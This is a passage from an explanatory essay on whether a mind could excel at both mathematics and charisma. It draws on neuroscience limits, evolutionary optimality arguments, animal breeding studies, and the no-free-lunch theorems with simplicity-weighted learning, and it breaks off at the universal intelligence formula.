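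Size competes with speed in a brain because signals take longer to cross a larger one. A signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In an optical fibre, a signal covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time. Ignoring delays in the equipment at each end, a machine could be as wide as a continent before signals took as long to cross it as they take to cross that brain.

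Thinner axons would save space and energy, but they would be unreliable. A neuron produces spikes by opening and closing ion channels, tiny protein valves in its membrane. Heat makes these valves open at random. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that one accidental opening makes little difference in an axon of ordinary width but can start a false spike in a very thin one.

*Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring* (Faisal, White and Laughlin, 2005) uses a mathematical model to find how thin an axon could get. The rate of false spikes rises exponentially as the diameter shrinks. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. The average axon in the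 cortex is about 300 nanometres wide, so there is little room left to shrink.

A neuron can reduce the noise by using more ion channels, so that a few accidental openings matter less. If the channels open independently, halving the relative noise takes four times as many channels, which requires a larger axon. Stiffer channels would also reduce the noise, but switching them would take more energy. In a given axon, reliability and low energy use therefore conflict structurally, because both depend on the channels' stiffness. A brain with more energy and space can still have reliable axons.

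Transistors are much smaller than axons but have a similar problem. When their features were about 14 nanometres across, engineers worried that below 10 nanometres a single misplaced atom of boron could change how a transistor behaved. Manufacturers have since adopted designs that depend less on where such atoms land. Computers can also store extra bits to detect and correct errors. Evolution has much less freedom to replace the brain's basic parts.

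None of this sets a fixed ceiling, even for brains. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Laughlin says he instead expects diminishing returns from further investment in a brain. Kaura's essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* cites energy, birth canals and noisy axons as evidence that human limits are biological. Birth canals are a biological limit, but energy, wiring and noise constrain any physical system that sends signals. Machines therefore face these constraints too, often at very different scales, and that difference may be enough for Kaura's argument. These constraints limit how much brain a person can have, but none of them specifically forces a tradeoff between mathematics and charisma.

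### One thing at a time

Attention is a more plausible source of competition. When people have to press a key on hearing a tone and also name a letter that appears a moment later, they usually name the letter late, as if they had to finish the first decision before starting the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and it typically lasts a few tenths of a second. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, though a player who could examine hundreds at once would have a large advantage.

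Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculated how fast people think and act, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist writes two words a second, with about five characters in each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is

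2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded process information at a similar rate. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Rates for other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough figure, but all these rates are far below the billion or so bits per second that the senses take in.

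The calculation leaves out a lot of what the brain does. It counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). In *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. A charismatic speaker also uses tone, timing and facial expression, which a count of words misses, and much of that is automatic. An experienced driver can chat on an empty road, and someone with well-practised social skills may likewise have attention left for other things.

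Adding neurons might not raise the limit of about 10 bits per second on human behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit information at that rate. They suspect that the limit comes from how the brain organises thought, perhaps because early nervous systems only had to steer one body in one direction at a time.

People who want to do mathematics and also persuade others must divide their attention between the two, and a bigger brain of the same design might not give them more attention to divide. Two people can each take one task and work at the same time, and so can two copies of a computer program. Today's language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but an operator with enough chips can have the same model hold thousands of conversations at once.

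### Social and physical reasoning

One experiment compared abilities fairly close to charm and mathematics. In *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012) scanned 45 college students with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The students answered yes-or-no questions about two kinds of problem, each presented in both written passages and videos. One kind involved thinking about what other people might feel or believe, and the other involved predicting how physical objects would behave. The researchers also scanned the students at rest for comparison.

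Social problems increased activity in one network of brain areas and pushed activity in another below its resting level. Physical problems did the opposite. Both kinds of problem came from outside and required work, according to Case Western Reserve University, where Jack works. That counts against two earlier explanations of the opposition between the networks. Some researchers thought that one network handled demanding tasks while the other let the mind wander, and some thought that one dealt with the outside world and the other with inner thoughts. The networks also tended to move in opposite directions while people rested. Jack and colleagues concluded that the brain has a physiological limit on using both ways of thinking at once. The Creativity Post's *Social and Mechanical Reasoning Inhibit Each Other* reports their explanation that people need to distinguish conscious persons from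 objects that they can use as they like.

This is good evidence that two kinds of thinking conflict at a given moment, but not that being good at one makes a person bad at the other. When you bend your elbow, your nervous system relaxes the triceps so that the biceps can pull, but people with strong biceps don't have weak triceps as a result. Similarly, the students could solve a social problem and then a physical one shortly afterwards. The experiment measured brain activity during tasks and didn't test whether training one skill makes the other decline. Showing a lifelong tradeoff would require more evidence, for example that years of mathematics weaken the social network even while a person is using it.

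The conflict could still matter in tasks that need both kinds of thinking at once. A tutor explaining a proof to a frustrated student has to follow the logic and watch the student's face. If the tutor's brain alternates between the two, the tutor might miss a mistake or a sign of distress. But the two kinds of thinking may not always conflict. In 2015, Roger Beaty and colleagues reported that parts of two similar networks worked together while people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects.

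### One lifetime and a slow channel

People can do only so much at once because their attention is limited, and they can learn only so much in a lifetime. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that many features of human intelligence are solutions to limits on time, computation and communication.

Everything a person learns must fit into less than a million hours, and some things have to be learnable much faster. People who needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise a tiger would not have survived. Humans therefore need strong inductive biases, which are factors other than the data that influence what a learner concludes. These biases save time when they fit the world, but they can slow learning or cause mistakes when they do not.

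Lifespan also affects how long it makes sense to keep learning new things, because a new skill is worth more to someone who will have many chances to use it. A mathematician who expected to live for 500 years might sensibly spend a decade learning to tell stories, but most mathematicians with a normal lifespan have better uses for that time.

The brain is less likely to run out of room for what it learns. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They put the upper limit on storage in the brain's synapses at about 50 terabytes, so even a thousandth of that would be enough. This assumes that unconscious learning adds little, which is uncertain, and the taxi drivers suggest that a particular structure can still run short of space. But on these figures, people shouldn't have to forget social skills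 to make room for more mathematics.

Limited computation makes people break problems into parts. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by using a gigantic table of solutions. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and use intermediate goals, such as completing one side. They accept a longer solution because it takes far less memory and computation to find. Griffiths argues that a system with enough computation wouldn't need such subgoals, and he notes that some moves by AI systems have seemed alien to Go experts because no obvious subgoal explained them.

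People also cannot copy what they know directly into another brain, so they have to use language, pictures and demonstrations. Zheng and Meister put comfortable English narration at about 13 bits per second, and their survey includes an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. This limit is why teaching and writing matter so much to humans, and why groups divide up their work. Griffiths points out that division of labour lets each person learn from more data in one area. The limit also suggests another reason why mathematicians specialise. A group may do better when one member studies mathematics and another learns to negotiate, even if the two skills don't conflict.

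Machines need not have the same limits. A robot that met a tiger could send its experience to other robots before the tiger destroyed it. A connection carrying 100 gigabits per second can copy a one-terabyte trained model in 80 seconds, while sending it at 39 bits per second would take about 6,500 years. Engineers can duplicate a model that is good at mathematics, but it is harder to add that skill to a different model without disturbing its other skills.

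Griffiths expects machine intelligence to differ in kind from ours, not just to have fewer limits. If fast learning and subgoals are solutions to human problems, a machine without those problems may not develop them. This is a reason to expect machines to perform far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. But machines have their own constraints, and they also learn from people. Language models now often break difficult problems into steps, perhaps for both reasons.

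### What machines pay instead

The brain is still much more energy-efficient than computers. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites an estimate that the brain's synapses do the rough equivalent of at least 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second on about 15 watts, but warns against taking the comparison literally. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts. On this estimate, matching the brain would take about 100 H100s, which would use 70,000 watts, more than 4,000 times the brain's power. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. In that case, one H100 would be enough, and it would use about 50 times the brain's power. Copying the brain's details can take much more power. *Information Thermodynamics*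 gives a figure of about 400,000 watts for the supercomputer that the Blue Brain Project used to simulate brain tissue.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors, is another limit. For each token a standard language model writes, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If the parameters take up 60 gigabytes and the chip can read 3 terabytes a second, it can read them all 50 times a second, which limits a single conversation to roughly 50 tokens a second. The chip can use each reading for many conversations at once, so it can produce more tokens in total when it handles many conversations than when it handles one.

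Machines also need far more training data than people do. Griffiths calculates that speaking the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take more than 5,000 years, though he treats each token as a word, so the true figure is probably closer to 4,000. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. If good data are scarce, developers may have to choose between collecting more mathematics and more conversation, and machines would then have a budget tradeoff of their own.

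The table compares the two sets of constraints. The figures for machines are examples, since designs and budgets vary a great deal.

| Constraint | Size in humans | Counterpart in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts | 700 watts for one H100 chip; operators can add power, but the brain is much more efficient |
| Volume and birth | About 1,200 cubic centimetres; the newborn's head must fit through the pelvis | No birth limit; hardware can fill a building |
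| Wiring | Up to 4 kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre of cortex | Links within and between chips; moving data can cost far more energy than arithmetic |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
| Noise | Axons become too noisy at about 150 to 200 nanometres | Much smaller parts, which also vary at random; error correction helps |
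| Attention and action | One demanding train of thought, at roughly 10 bits per second | Many copies or conversations at once; memory bandwidth limits the speed of each |
| Learning | Less than a million hours of experience | Trillions of tokens, if enough good data and computing power are available |
| Communication | About 13 to 39 bits per second in speech | Copies of a whole model in minutes; combining skills from different models is harder |

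## Does evolution's failure to make us smarter show that a better mind is impossible?

Natural selection has acted on our ancestors for more than 200,000 generations since they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees. If it could produce a mind with more mathematical ability, more charisma and no serious drawbacks, it seems that it should have done so by now. We don't have such a mind, so the argument goes that any improvement must have a hidden drawback.

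The argument is stronger than it may look. People differ in mental ability and the differences are partly heritable, so natural selection can act on them. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so selection can clearly change brains. Even small advantages can spread. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a book chapter on enhancing human abilities, cites a calculation for a mutation that raises fitness (the expected number of surviving offspring) by 0.1 percent. The mutation takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to 50 percent. With a 10 percent advantage, it takes 92 generations. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so a useful improvement with few drawbacks could have spread in that time.

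### Drugs and their side effects

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig used this argument to question the hope that drugs could make healthy people smarter. Mice with extra NMDA receptors, proteins that help strengthen connections between neurons, have better memories. Hills and Hertwig knew of no natural population with this seemingly trivial change. If better memory is simply good, they asked, why aren't we smarter already? They answered that selection has already balanced the benefits of each ability against its drawbacks, both within tasks and between them.

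Within a task, the difficulty is often knowing when to stop. Someone who is trying to name as many animals as possible has to decide when to give up on birds and move on to fish. Suppose each category yields 1 − e^(−0.6t) points after t seconds, so that returns diminish, and switching to the next category takes T seconds. The average yield in points per second is then

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + T).

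Hills and Hertwig use this function with T = 5. The average yield is highest if the person leaves each category when its current yield has fallen to that average, after about 2.9 seconds. The last column of the table is for a mind that switches ten times as fast.

| Seconds on each category | Points per minute if switching takes 5 seconds | Points per minute if switching takes 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
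| 1 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

If switching takes 5 seconds, a drug that prolongs focus will help someone who gives up after one second and harm someone who already stays for three. A graph of performance against dose would then look like an upside-down U. Some trials fit this prediction. In one, modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped weak performers on a word-association puzzle but made strong performers worse.

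The wider evidence on these drugs is mixed. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, cite a meta-analysis which found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved healthy people's long-term memory but did not significantly improve their attention. Modafinil clearly helped people who had lost sleep. In rested people it improved performance on some tasks, often had no effect and occasionally did harm. Side effects of the two drugs included headaches, nervousness and insomnia.

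Part of the upside-down U may also be a statistical artefact. When researchers sort people by how they performed on a placebo, the lowest group includes some who were having a bad day and would probably have done better next time anyway. Even a real upside-down U shows only that a mind of a given design has a best setting. In the table, no dose can lift the slow switcher much above 6.3 points a minute, while the fast switcher can reach 18. The fast switcher still faces a structural conflict between persisting and switching, but it can perform much better.

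Hills and Hertwig's first example of a tradeoff between tasks is the human pelvis, since a wider one would make birth safer but walking less efficient. High doses of caffeine can likewise cause anxiety and unsteady hands. The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limits, had trouble remembering faces because their expressions kept changing. People with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) adds that mice engineered for better memory were also more sensitive to pain.

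If selection has found the best balance between two abilities, moving away from that balance loses more than it gains. In the square-root model, a mind that splits 100 units evenly and then moves 20 from charisma to maths gains 1.3 in maths and loses 1.6 in charisma. Hills and Hertwig conclude that a "supermind" with every ability enhanced remains possible but is extremely unlikely given evolutionary theory.

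That may be a reasonable forecast about pills, which alter the brain's chemistry without changing its basic design. It is less informative about other designs, and Hills and Hertwig deny that the human mind is optimally designed. Some of their evidence is also weak. Shereshevsky is a single case, and they rely on a hypothesis that gene variants behind Tay-Sachs and related diseases spread among Ashkenazi Jews because the variants raised intelligence. Nobody seems to have shown that carriers score higher on intelligence tests.

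### Breeding animals to learn

Breeding experiments test the argument more directly by selecting for learning or for traits that may support it. In the early 2000s, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to remember which of two foods had tasted bitter. The flies became better learners, but their larvae competed less well than ordinary larvae when food was scarce. Kawecki's group later found that flies bred for learning also died younger. So the species had the genetic variation it needed to learn better, but in the wild these disadvantages presumably outweighed the benefit.

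Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, worked with guppies bred for large or small brains relative to their bodies. In each generation the researchers bred from the offspring of the top or bottom fifth of pairs. After two generations the two lines differed in relative brain size by 9 percent. Large-brained females were better than small-brained females at learning to tell two symbols from four, but the males showed no difference. The researchers then had 36 males swim through a maze to reach a female, once a day for two weeks. Over the last three days, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average and small-brained males took 86. The large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

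Faster learning doesn't require a bigger brain. In *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) studied mice bred for a high or low basal metabolic rate, the rate at which an animal uses energy at rest. The high-metabolism mice had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but not significantly larger brains. Yet they were faster than the low-metabolism mice at learning which bottle held sugar water and, in a separate test, at learning to avoid a bottle of bitter liquid. The connections between neurons in their hippocampus also strengthened more after stimulation.

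The high-metabolism mice ate more and also invested more in reproduction, so their faster learning did not take resources away from their guts or their offspring. It did require extra food, which the laboratory supplied. The experiment had only one high-metabolism line and one low-metabolism line, so chance genetic differences could have contributed. However, the difference in how far the connections strengthened was much larger than the researchers expected from chance alone.

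In all three species, the known drawbacks affected the body, offspring or the food supply. The experiments tested few mental abilities, so they can't rule out harm to others. But the results fit budget tradeoffs better than a conflict between kinds of thinking. They support the premise that selection doesn't favor better learning when its drawbacks are too great, but not the conclusion that a better mind is impossible, because the researchers bred animals that learned better than others of their species.

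### Three answers to the challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg turn the argument into a test for any proposed improvement, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would really be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? Someone with no good answer should suspect a hidden drawback. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that this reasoning treats evolution as if it produced optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is meant to find where evolution falls short, and that overrating evolution would only make the test reject too many good ideas. They accept three kinds of answer to the challenge.

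A tradeoff that suited our ancestors may not suit us. Hunter-gatherers seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten, and no need to prove theorems. Writing is about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations. Even if everyone had needed arithmetic since then, a new gene variant that helped with it would have required a reproductive advantage of about 4 percent to spread from 0.01 percent of people to half of them. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve formal mathematics. They suggest that these changes might leave less brain tissue for smell, planning movements, navigating by landmarks or seeing motion.

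This answer works less well for charisma. Our ancestors needed allies and mates, so selection presumably favoured charm for a long time, and the easy improvements may be gone, though modern speakers face new demands, such as winning over millions of strangers instead of a few dozen acquaintances. Listeners may also have evolved to resist charm, since a charming person can exploit them. If so, human charisma may reflect a balance between speakers and listeners more than any limit on what a brain could do.

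Food is now more plentiful, and caesarean sections have loosened the limit on head size at birth, but the likely gain from larger brains looks modest. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and the 2021 version gives about 0.4. At those correlations, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would have an expected IQ about five or six points above average. The correlation also doesn't show that enlarging a particular person's brain would raise their IQ.

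Evolution may not have produced a mental improvement that people would want, because selection favours traits that leave more descendants and people care about other things. Someone so absorbed in theorems that they had no children would be an evolutionary failure, but might have a life that many mathematicians would envy. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who gives this answer needs a plausible account of how the change would reduce fitness, and must be willing to accept that effect. Otherwise the unknown drawback might be a serious illness.

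Selection can even favour what looks like worse thinking. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, trained pheasant chicks to find mealworms, then reversed the rule, putting the food in the places that had been empty. They later released the birds into the wild and had usable data on 154 of them. Chicks that were slow to learn the reversed rule were more likely to survive to four months. Most similar studies in other species have linked better performance to signs of higher fitness, but this result shows that mental flexibility doesn't always help an animal survive.

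Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, makes the much broader claim that other species could have met the physical requirements for human-like intelligence, but that selection usually doesn't retain it because the emotional and social complexity it needs also does harm. This hypothesis is hard to test because human-like intelligence has evolved only once.

What we want from charisma also differs from what selection favoured. Selection would have favoured charm that won mates and allies, while a school might want teachers whose charm keeps pupils interested in lessons. Bostrom and Sandberg give the related example of compassion. A very compassionate hunter-gatherer might have made less credible threats of revenge, or spared enemies who came back later. Many people today would consider the same compassion in a neighbour an improvement.

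Natural selection changes an existing design in small steps, and each step has to be an improvement. It can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though some large change would make it better. Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example. Losing it might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may have been unable to remove it gradually. Some mental abilities may be stuck in the same way, although nobody knows which.

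Brains also can't grow silicon chips. A cheap chip does exact arithmetic far faster than any person, and a mind with digital memory could recall every earlier conversation with each person it was trying to persuade. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that the challenge still applies if evolution could have produced the same ability by another route. Brains can learn exact arithmetic, for instance, so the lack of silicon doesn't fully explain why most of us are slow at it. The rest of the explanation is that exact arithmetic brought our ancestors no reward.

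### How far the reply goes

The three answers affect the frontier differently. New values, or a new demand such as arithmetic, only give us a reason to prefer another point on the same frontier. Extra food pushes the frontier outward, and new materials could replace it with a different one. In the square-root model with 100 units, someone who values maths twice as much as charisma does best with an 80–20 split, but by that person's weighting this is only about 5 percent better than an even split. Doubling the budget improves both abilities by 41 percent.

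Real minds needn't follow the square-root rule, and none of the three answers contains an estimate of how much better a design could be. A good answer removes one reason to expect an improvement to fail, but Bostrom and Sandberg say it may fail anyway. They were also writing mainly about feasible changes to human beings. Their reply shows that human tradeoffs need not be the best ones for our purposes, but not that anyone could build Kaura's mind, beside which we would look like mice or ants.

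Some evolved compromises may also reflect limits on any design. In *Beyond Comorbidity*, a paper on autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and depression, Griffin, Gosrani and Eccles (2026) reject the idea that evolution has selected for one optimal type of mind. They argue that every mind has strengths and weaknesses because no set of traits is ideal in every environment. Hoel argues similarly by comparing a general mind to an organism fit for every environment. But none of the paper's examples of the main types of evolutionary tradeoff, which include seeds, bones, hormones and peacock tails, is a tradeoff between mental abilities.

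We can tell a general limit from a human quirk by comparing designs with separate origins. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes independently. Vertebrate eyes have a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but octopus eyes don't, so the blind spot is a quirk of one lineage. In both kinds of eye, and in digital cameras, larger light detectors work better in the dark, while smaller ones packed closely together record finer detail. That tradeoff comes from the nature of light, though a larger eye or sensor can improve both sensitivity and detail.

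The same comparison suggests that mammals are not at the limit of what a given weight of brain can do. According to Arold, some birds with brains weighing less than 10 grams, built on a very different plan from ours, use tools and predict the behaviour of other birds. But he also notes that primates, whales, elephants and raccoons independently evolved von Economo neurons, which researchers have linked to complex social behaviour. Repeated solutions like this one may mean that there are few good alternatives.

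However, all these animals have brains made of neurons, so a compromise they share might come from that material. A machine that reached the same compromise would be better evidence of a general limit, provided it hadn't learned the compromise from people. Language models learn from human writing, so a weakness they share with us could be copied from us. The conflict between persisting and switching is a good candidate for a general limit, because it follows from having to do one thing at a time and researchers have described it in animals as different as roundworms and humans. Nobody seems to have comparable evidence for a conflict between mathematical ability and charisma.

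## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a mind that is good at everything?

Animal studies can show which tradeoffs affect brains, but establishing a limit on every possible mind would require something else, such as a mathematical proof. Some people who doubt that AI could far exceed humans cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search or learning methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. If this average were the right way to judge minds, no mind could be better than another overall, because any gain on one set of problems would bring an equal loss on the rest.

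### The theorem

The best-known no-free-lunch theorem is about search. Suppose a chemist has a list X of possible drugs, and testing drug x gives a result f(x) from a set Y of possible results. The chemist doesn't know the function f and wants to find the best drug in as few tests as possible. A search method is a rule that uses the results so far to choose the next drug to test. If there are ten drugs and each either works or doesn't, f could be any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions.

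Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two methods a and b and any number of tests m,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b).

Here d is a particular list of m results, P is the probability of getting that list, and the sum covers every possible function. So if all functions are equally likely, every method has the same chance of producing any given list of results, and no method finds good drugs faster than another on average. Someone looking for the highest point in a landscape would do just as well on average by always heading downhill, or by picking points at random, as by heading uphill.

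The theorem assumes that X and Y are finite, which holds for anything on a digital computer. It counts only tests of new points, so testing the same drug twice carries no penalty. It compares methods by their results, not by how much time or computing power they use. Its most important assumption here is that every function has equal weight.

### A case with eight functions

Wolpert had published a similar result about learning from examples in 1996. In the version given in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), a learner sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. If all ways of labelling the items are equally likely, the expected share of wrong guesses is (|Y| − 1)/|Y| for every learner, where |Y| is the number of possible labels, so it is one half when there are two labels.

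We can check this by hand with three inputs, A, B and C, and two possible outputs, 0 and 1. A learner sees the output for A and has to guess the outputs for B and C. The table compares a copier, which guesses that B and C have the same output as A, with a contrarian, which guesses that both have the other output.

| Outputs for A, B, C | Copier's correct guesses | Contrarian's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
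| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | 8 | 8 |

No other learner can do better. If the output for A is 0, four functions remain. B is 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so either guess about B is right in two of the four cases. The same is true of C, and the argument also works if the output for A is 1. Every learner is therefore right half the time.

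Now suppose that the two constant functions (0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1) have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The copier gets everything right on the constant functions, half right on four of the others and nothing right on the remaining two, so its expected score is

2 × 1/4 × 1 + 4 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The contrarian's expected score is 1/3. More generally, if each constant function has probability w and the other six are equally likely, the copier scores (1 + 4w)/3, which is more than half whenever w is more than 1/8. The copier is the better learner overall, though not on every problem, since it still fails completely on two functions.

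Uneven weights don't always help. Suppose B and C always differ and the four functions with this property are equally likely. This world has a pattern, but seeing A gives no information about whether B is 0 or 1, so every learner still averages one half. Wolpert and Macready agree that nobody in practice faces problems with equal weights, but they warn that the existence of structure doesn't justify using a particular method unless the method fits that structure.

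### Worlds where experience is useless

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the problem with weighting all possible worlds equally by imagining that the sky has been blue for the last thousand years. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. In almost all of the equally weighted worlds, past experience is no help in predicting what comes next, so on average humans do no better than lizards or a coin toss. But as a reader pointed out in reply to Hoel, humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of real problems.

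The loss that offsets an ability can also be very small on any one problem, because it can be spread over so many useless ones. Suppose that people only ever meet one function in a million, and that a learner gets every guess right on those. Its average over all functions must still be 50 percent, so it has to score about 49.99995 percent on the rest. Nobody could tell that score from guessing, or would have a reason to care, since people never meet those functions. Wolpert and Macready raise the related possibility that one search method beats another by a wide margin on some problems but never loses to it by a wide margin.

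So the theorem doesn't show that a mind must lose a useful amount of charisma to become better at mathematics. Both abilities could improve together while performance gets worse on problems that nobody has. To derive a tradeoff between them from the theorem, one would have to show that mathematical and social problems are so different that what helps with one hurts with the other.

### Why real problems favour some learners

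A standard way to define "structure" precisely is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million 1s have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can produce them. There are far fewer short programs than long strings of bits, so nearly all long strings are like the coin tosses. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

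Real data don't look like the uniformly random data that the no-free-lunch theorems assume. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data and collections of images, then used the networks to compress the labels. A model that predicts labels better than chance can save space, because one can store the model and corrections for its mistakes instead of the labels themselves. On most of the datasets the saving was large, even after counting the size of the model. For the image labels, they could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that the labels were drawn uniformly at random. They also proved that when labels are random, no model of limited size is likely to do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset.

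This leaves open the possibility that each field has its own kind of structure and needs its own specialist. To test that idea, Goldblum and colleagues took data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for vision. Although these data have no spatial pattern, the networks learned from them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on how often the networks would be wrong about new cases. GPT-3 also assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and this tendency was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained language models with random parameters had some bias toward simplicity.

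*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a similar result for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and the average error on unseen inputs over all of them is 0.5, as the theorem requires. But an ordinary neural network does better than chance on the simpler ones.

Lattimore and Hutter show how a preference for simplicity produces an advantage. If problems are generated by feeding coin tosses into a computer as if they were a program, short programs come up more often than long ones. A function f therefore gets a weight of roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its complexity in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. They prove that under this weighting, if the set of inputs is large enough, some learner will be wrong less than half the time on average. Their proof uses a learner, similar to the copier, that guesses 1 for the remaining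 items if every label so far has been 1. "Always 1" is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed level however many items there are, while the weight of each more complicated alternative shrinks toward zero.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result extremely weak, because it shows only that the advantage exists. They get a stronger result for a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. When the examples are a small random share of a large collection, its error rate is at most about twice the complexity of the true rule divided by the number of examples. For a rule that takes 5,000 bits to describe and a million random examples, that limit is roughly 1 percent. This learner needs no special knowledge of the subject, but no computer can run it exactly, since there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program.

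The learner also needs varied examples. Lattimore and Hutter imagine sixteen items numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight will conclude that the label is always 0, and will be wrong about the other eight. A mind with an excellent learning method could make the same mistake about people if it had met only mathematicians.

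### Simple problems that nobody can search quickly

Simplicity helps much less with search. The weights that let the copier win give a searcher no advantage, because they treat A, B and C alike, so the order of testing makes no difference. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint found in 2004 that all search methods tie if and only if every rearrangement of a function's outputs among its inputs is as likely as the original. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter explain this condition in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016).

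Weighting functions by simplicity breaks this tie, so some methods have an advantage. But Everitt and colleagues prove that the advantage is limited, at least in very large searches. The limit comes from functions that are 0 everywhere except at one point, like a haystack with one needle. Such a function is simple because the needle's position is enough to describe it, and that takes only about 20 bits for a million points. But a 0 gives no clue about where to look next, so every method needs about 500,000 tests on average.

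Guessing a random password is a problem of this kind. The most intelligent possible mind would need as many guesses as an unintelligent one, though it might think of a way to avoid guessing. This limits how good a mind can be at everything, but the limit applies equally to every mind, and giving up some charm would not make a mind better at guessing passwords. Everitt and colleagues also warn against pessimism, because their proof guarantees only that the expected number of tests grows in proportion to the size of the haystack, and the constant of proportionality could be as small as 2^(−100).

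### Universal intelligence

If problems don't all have equal weight, it makes sense to ask which mind performs best overall. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a way to measure this. An agent, π, takes actions in an environment, μ, which returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

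Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

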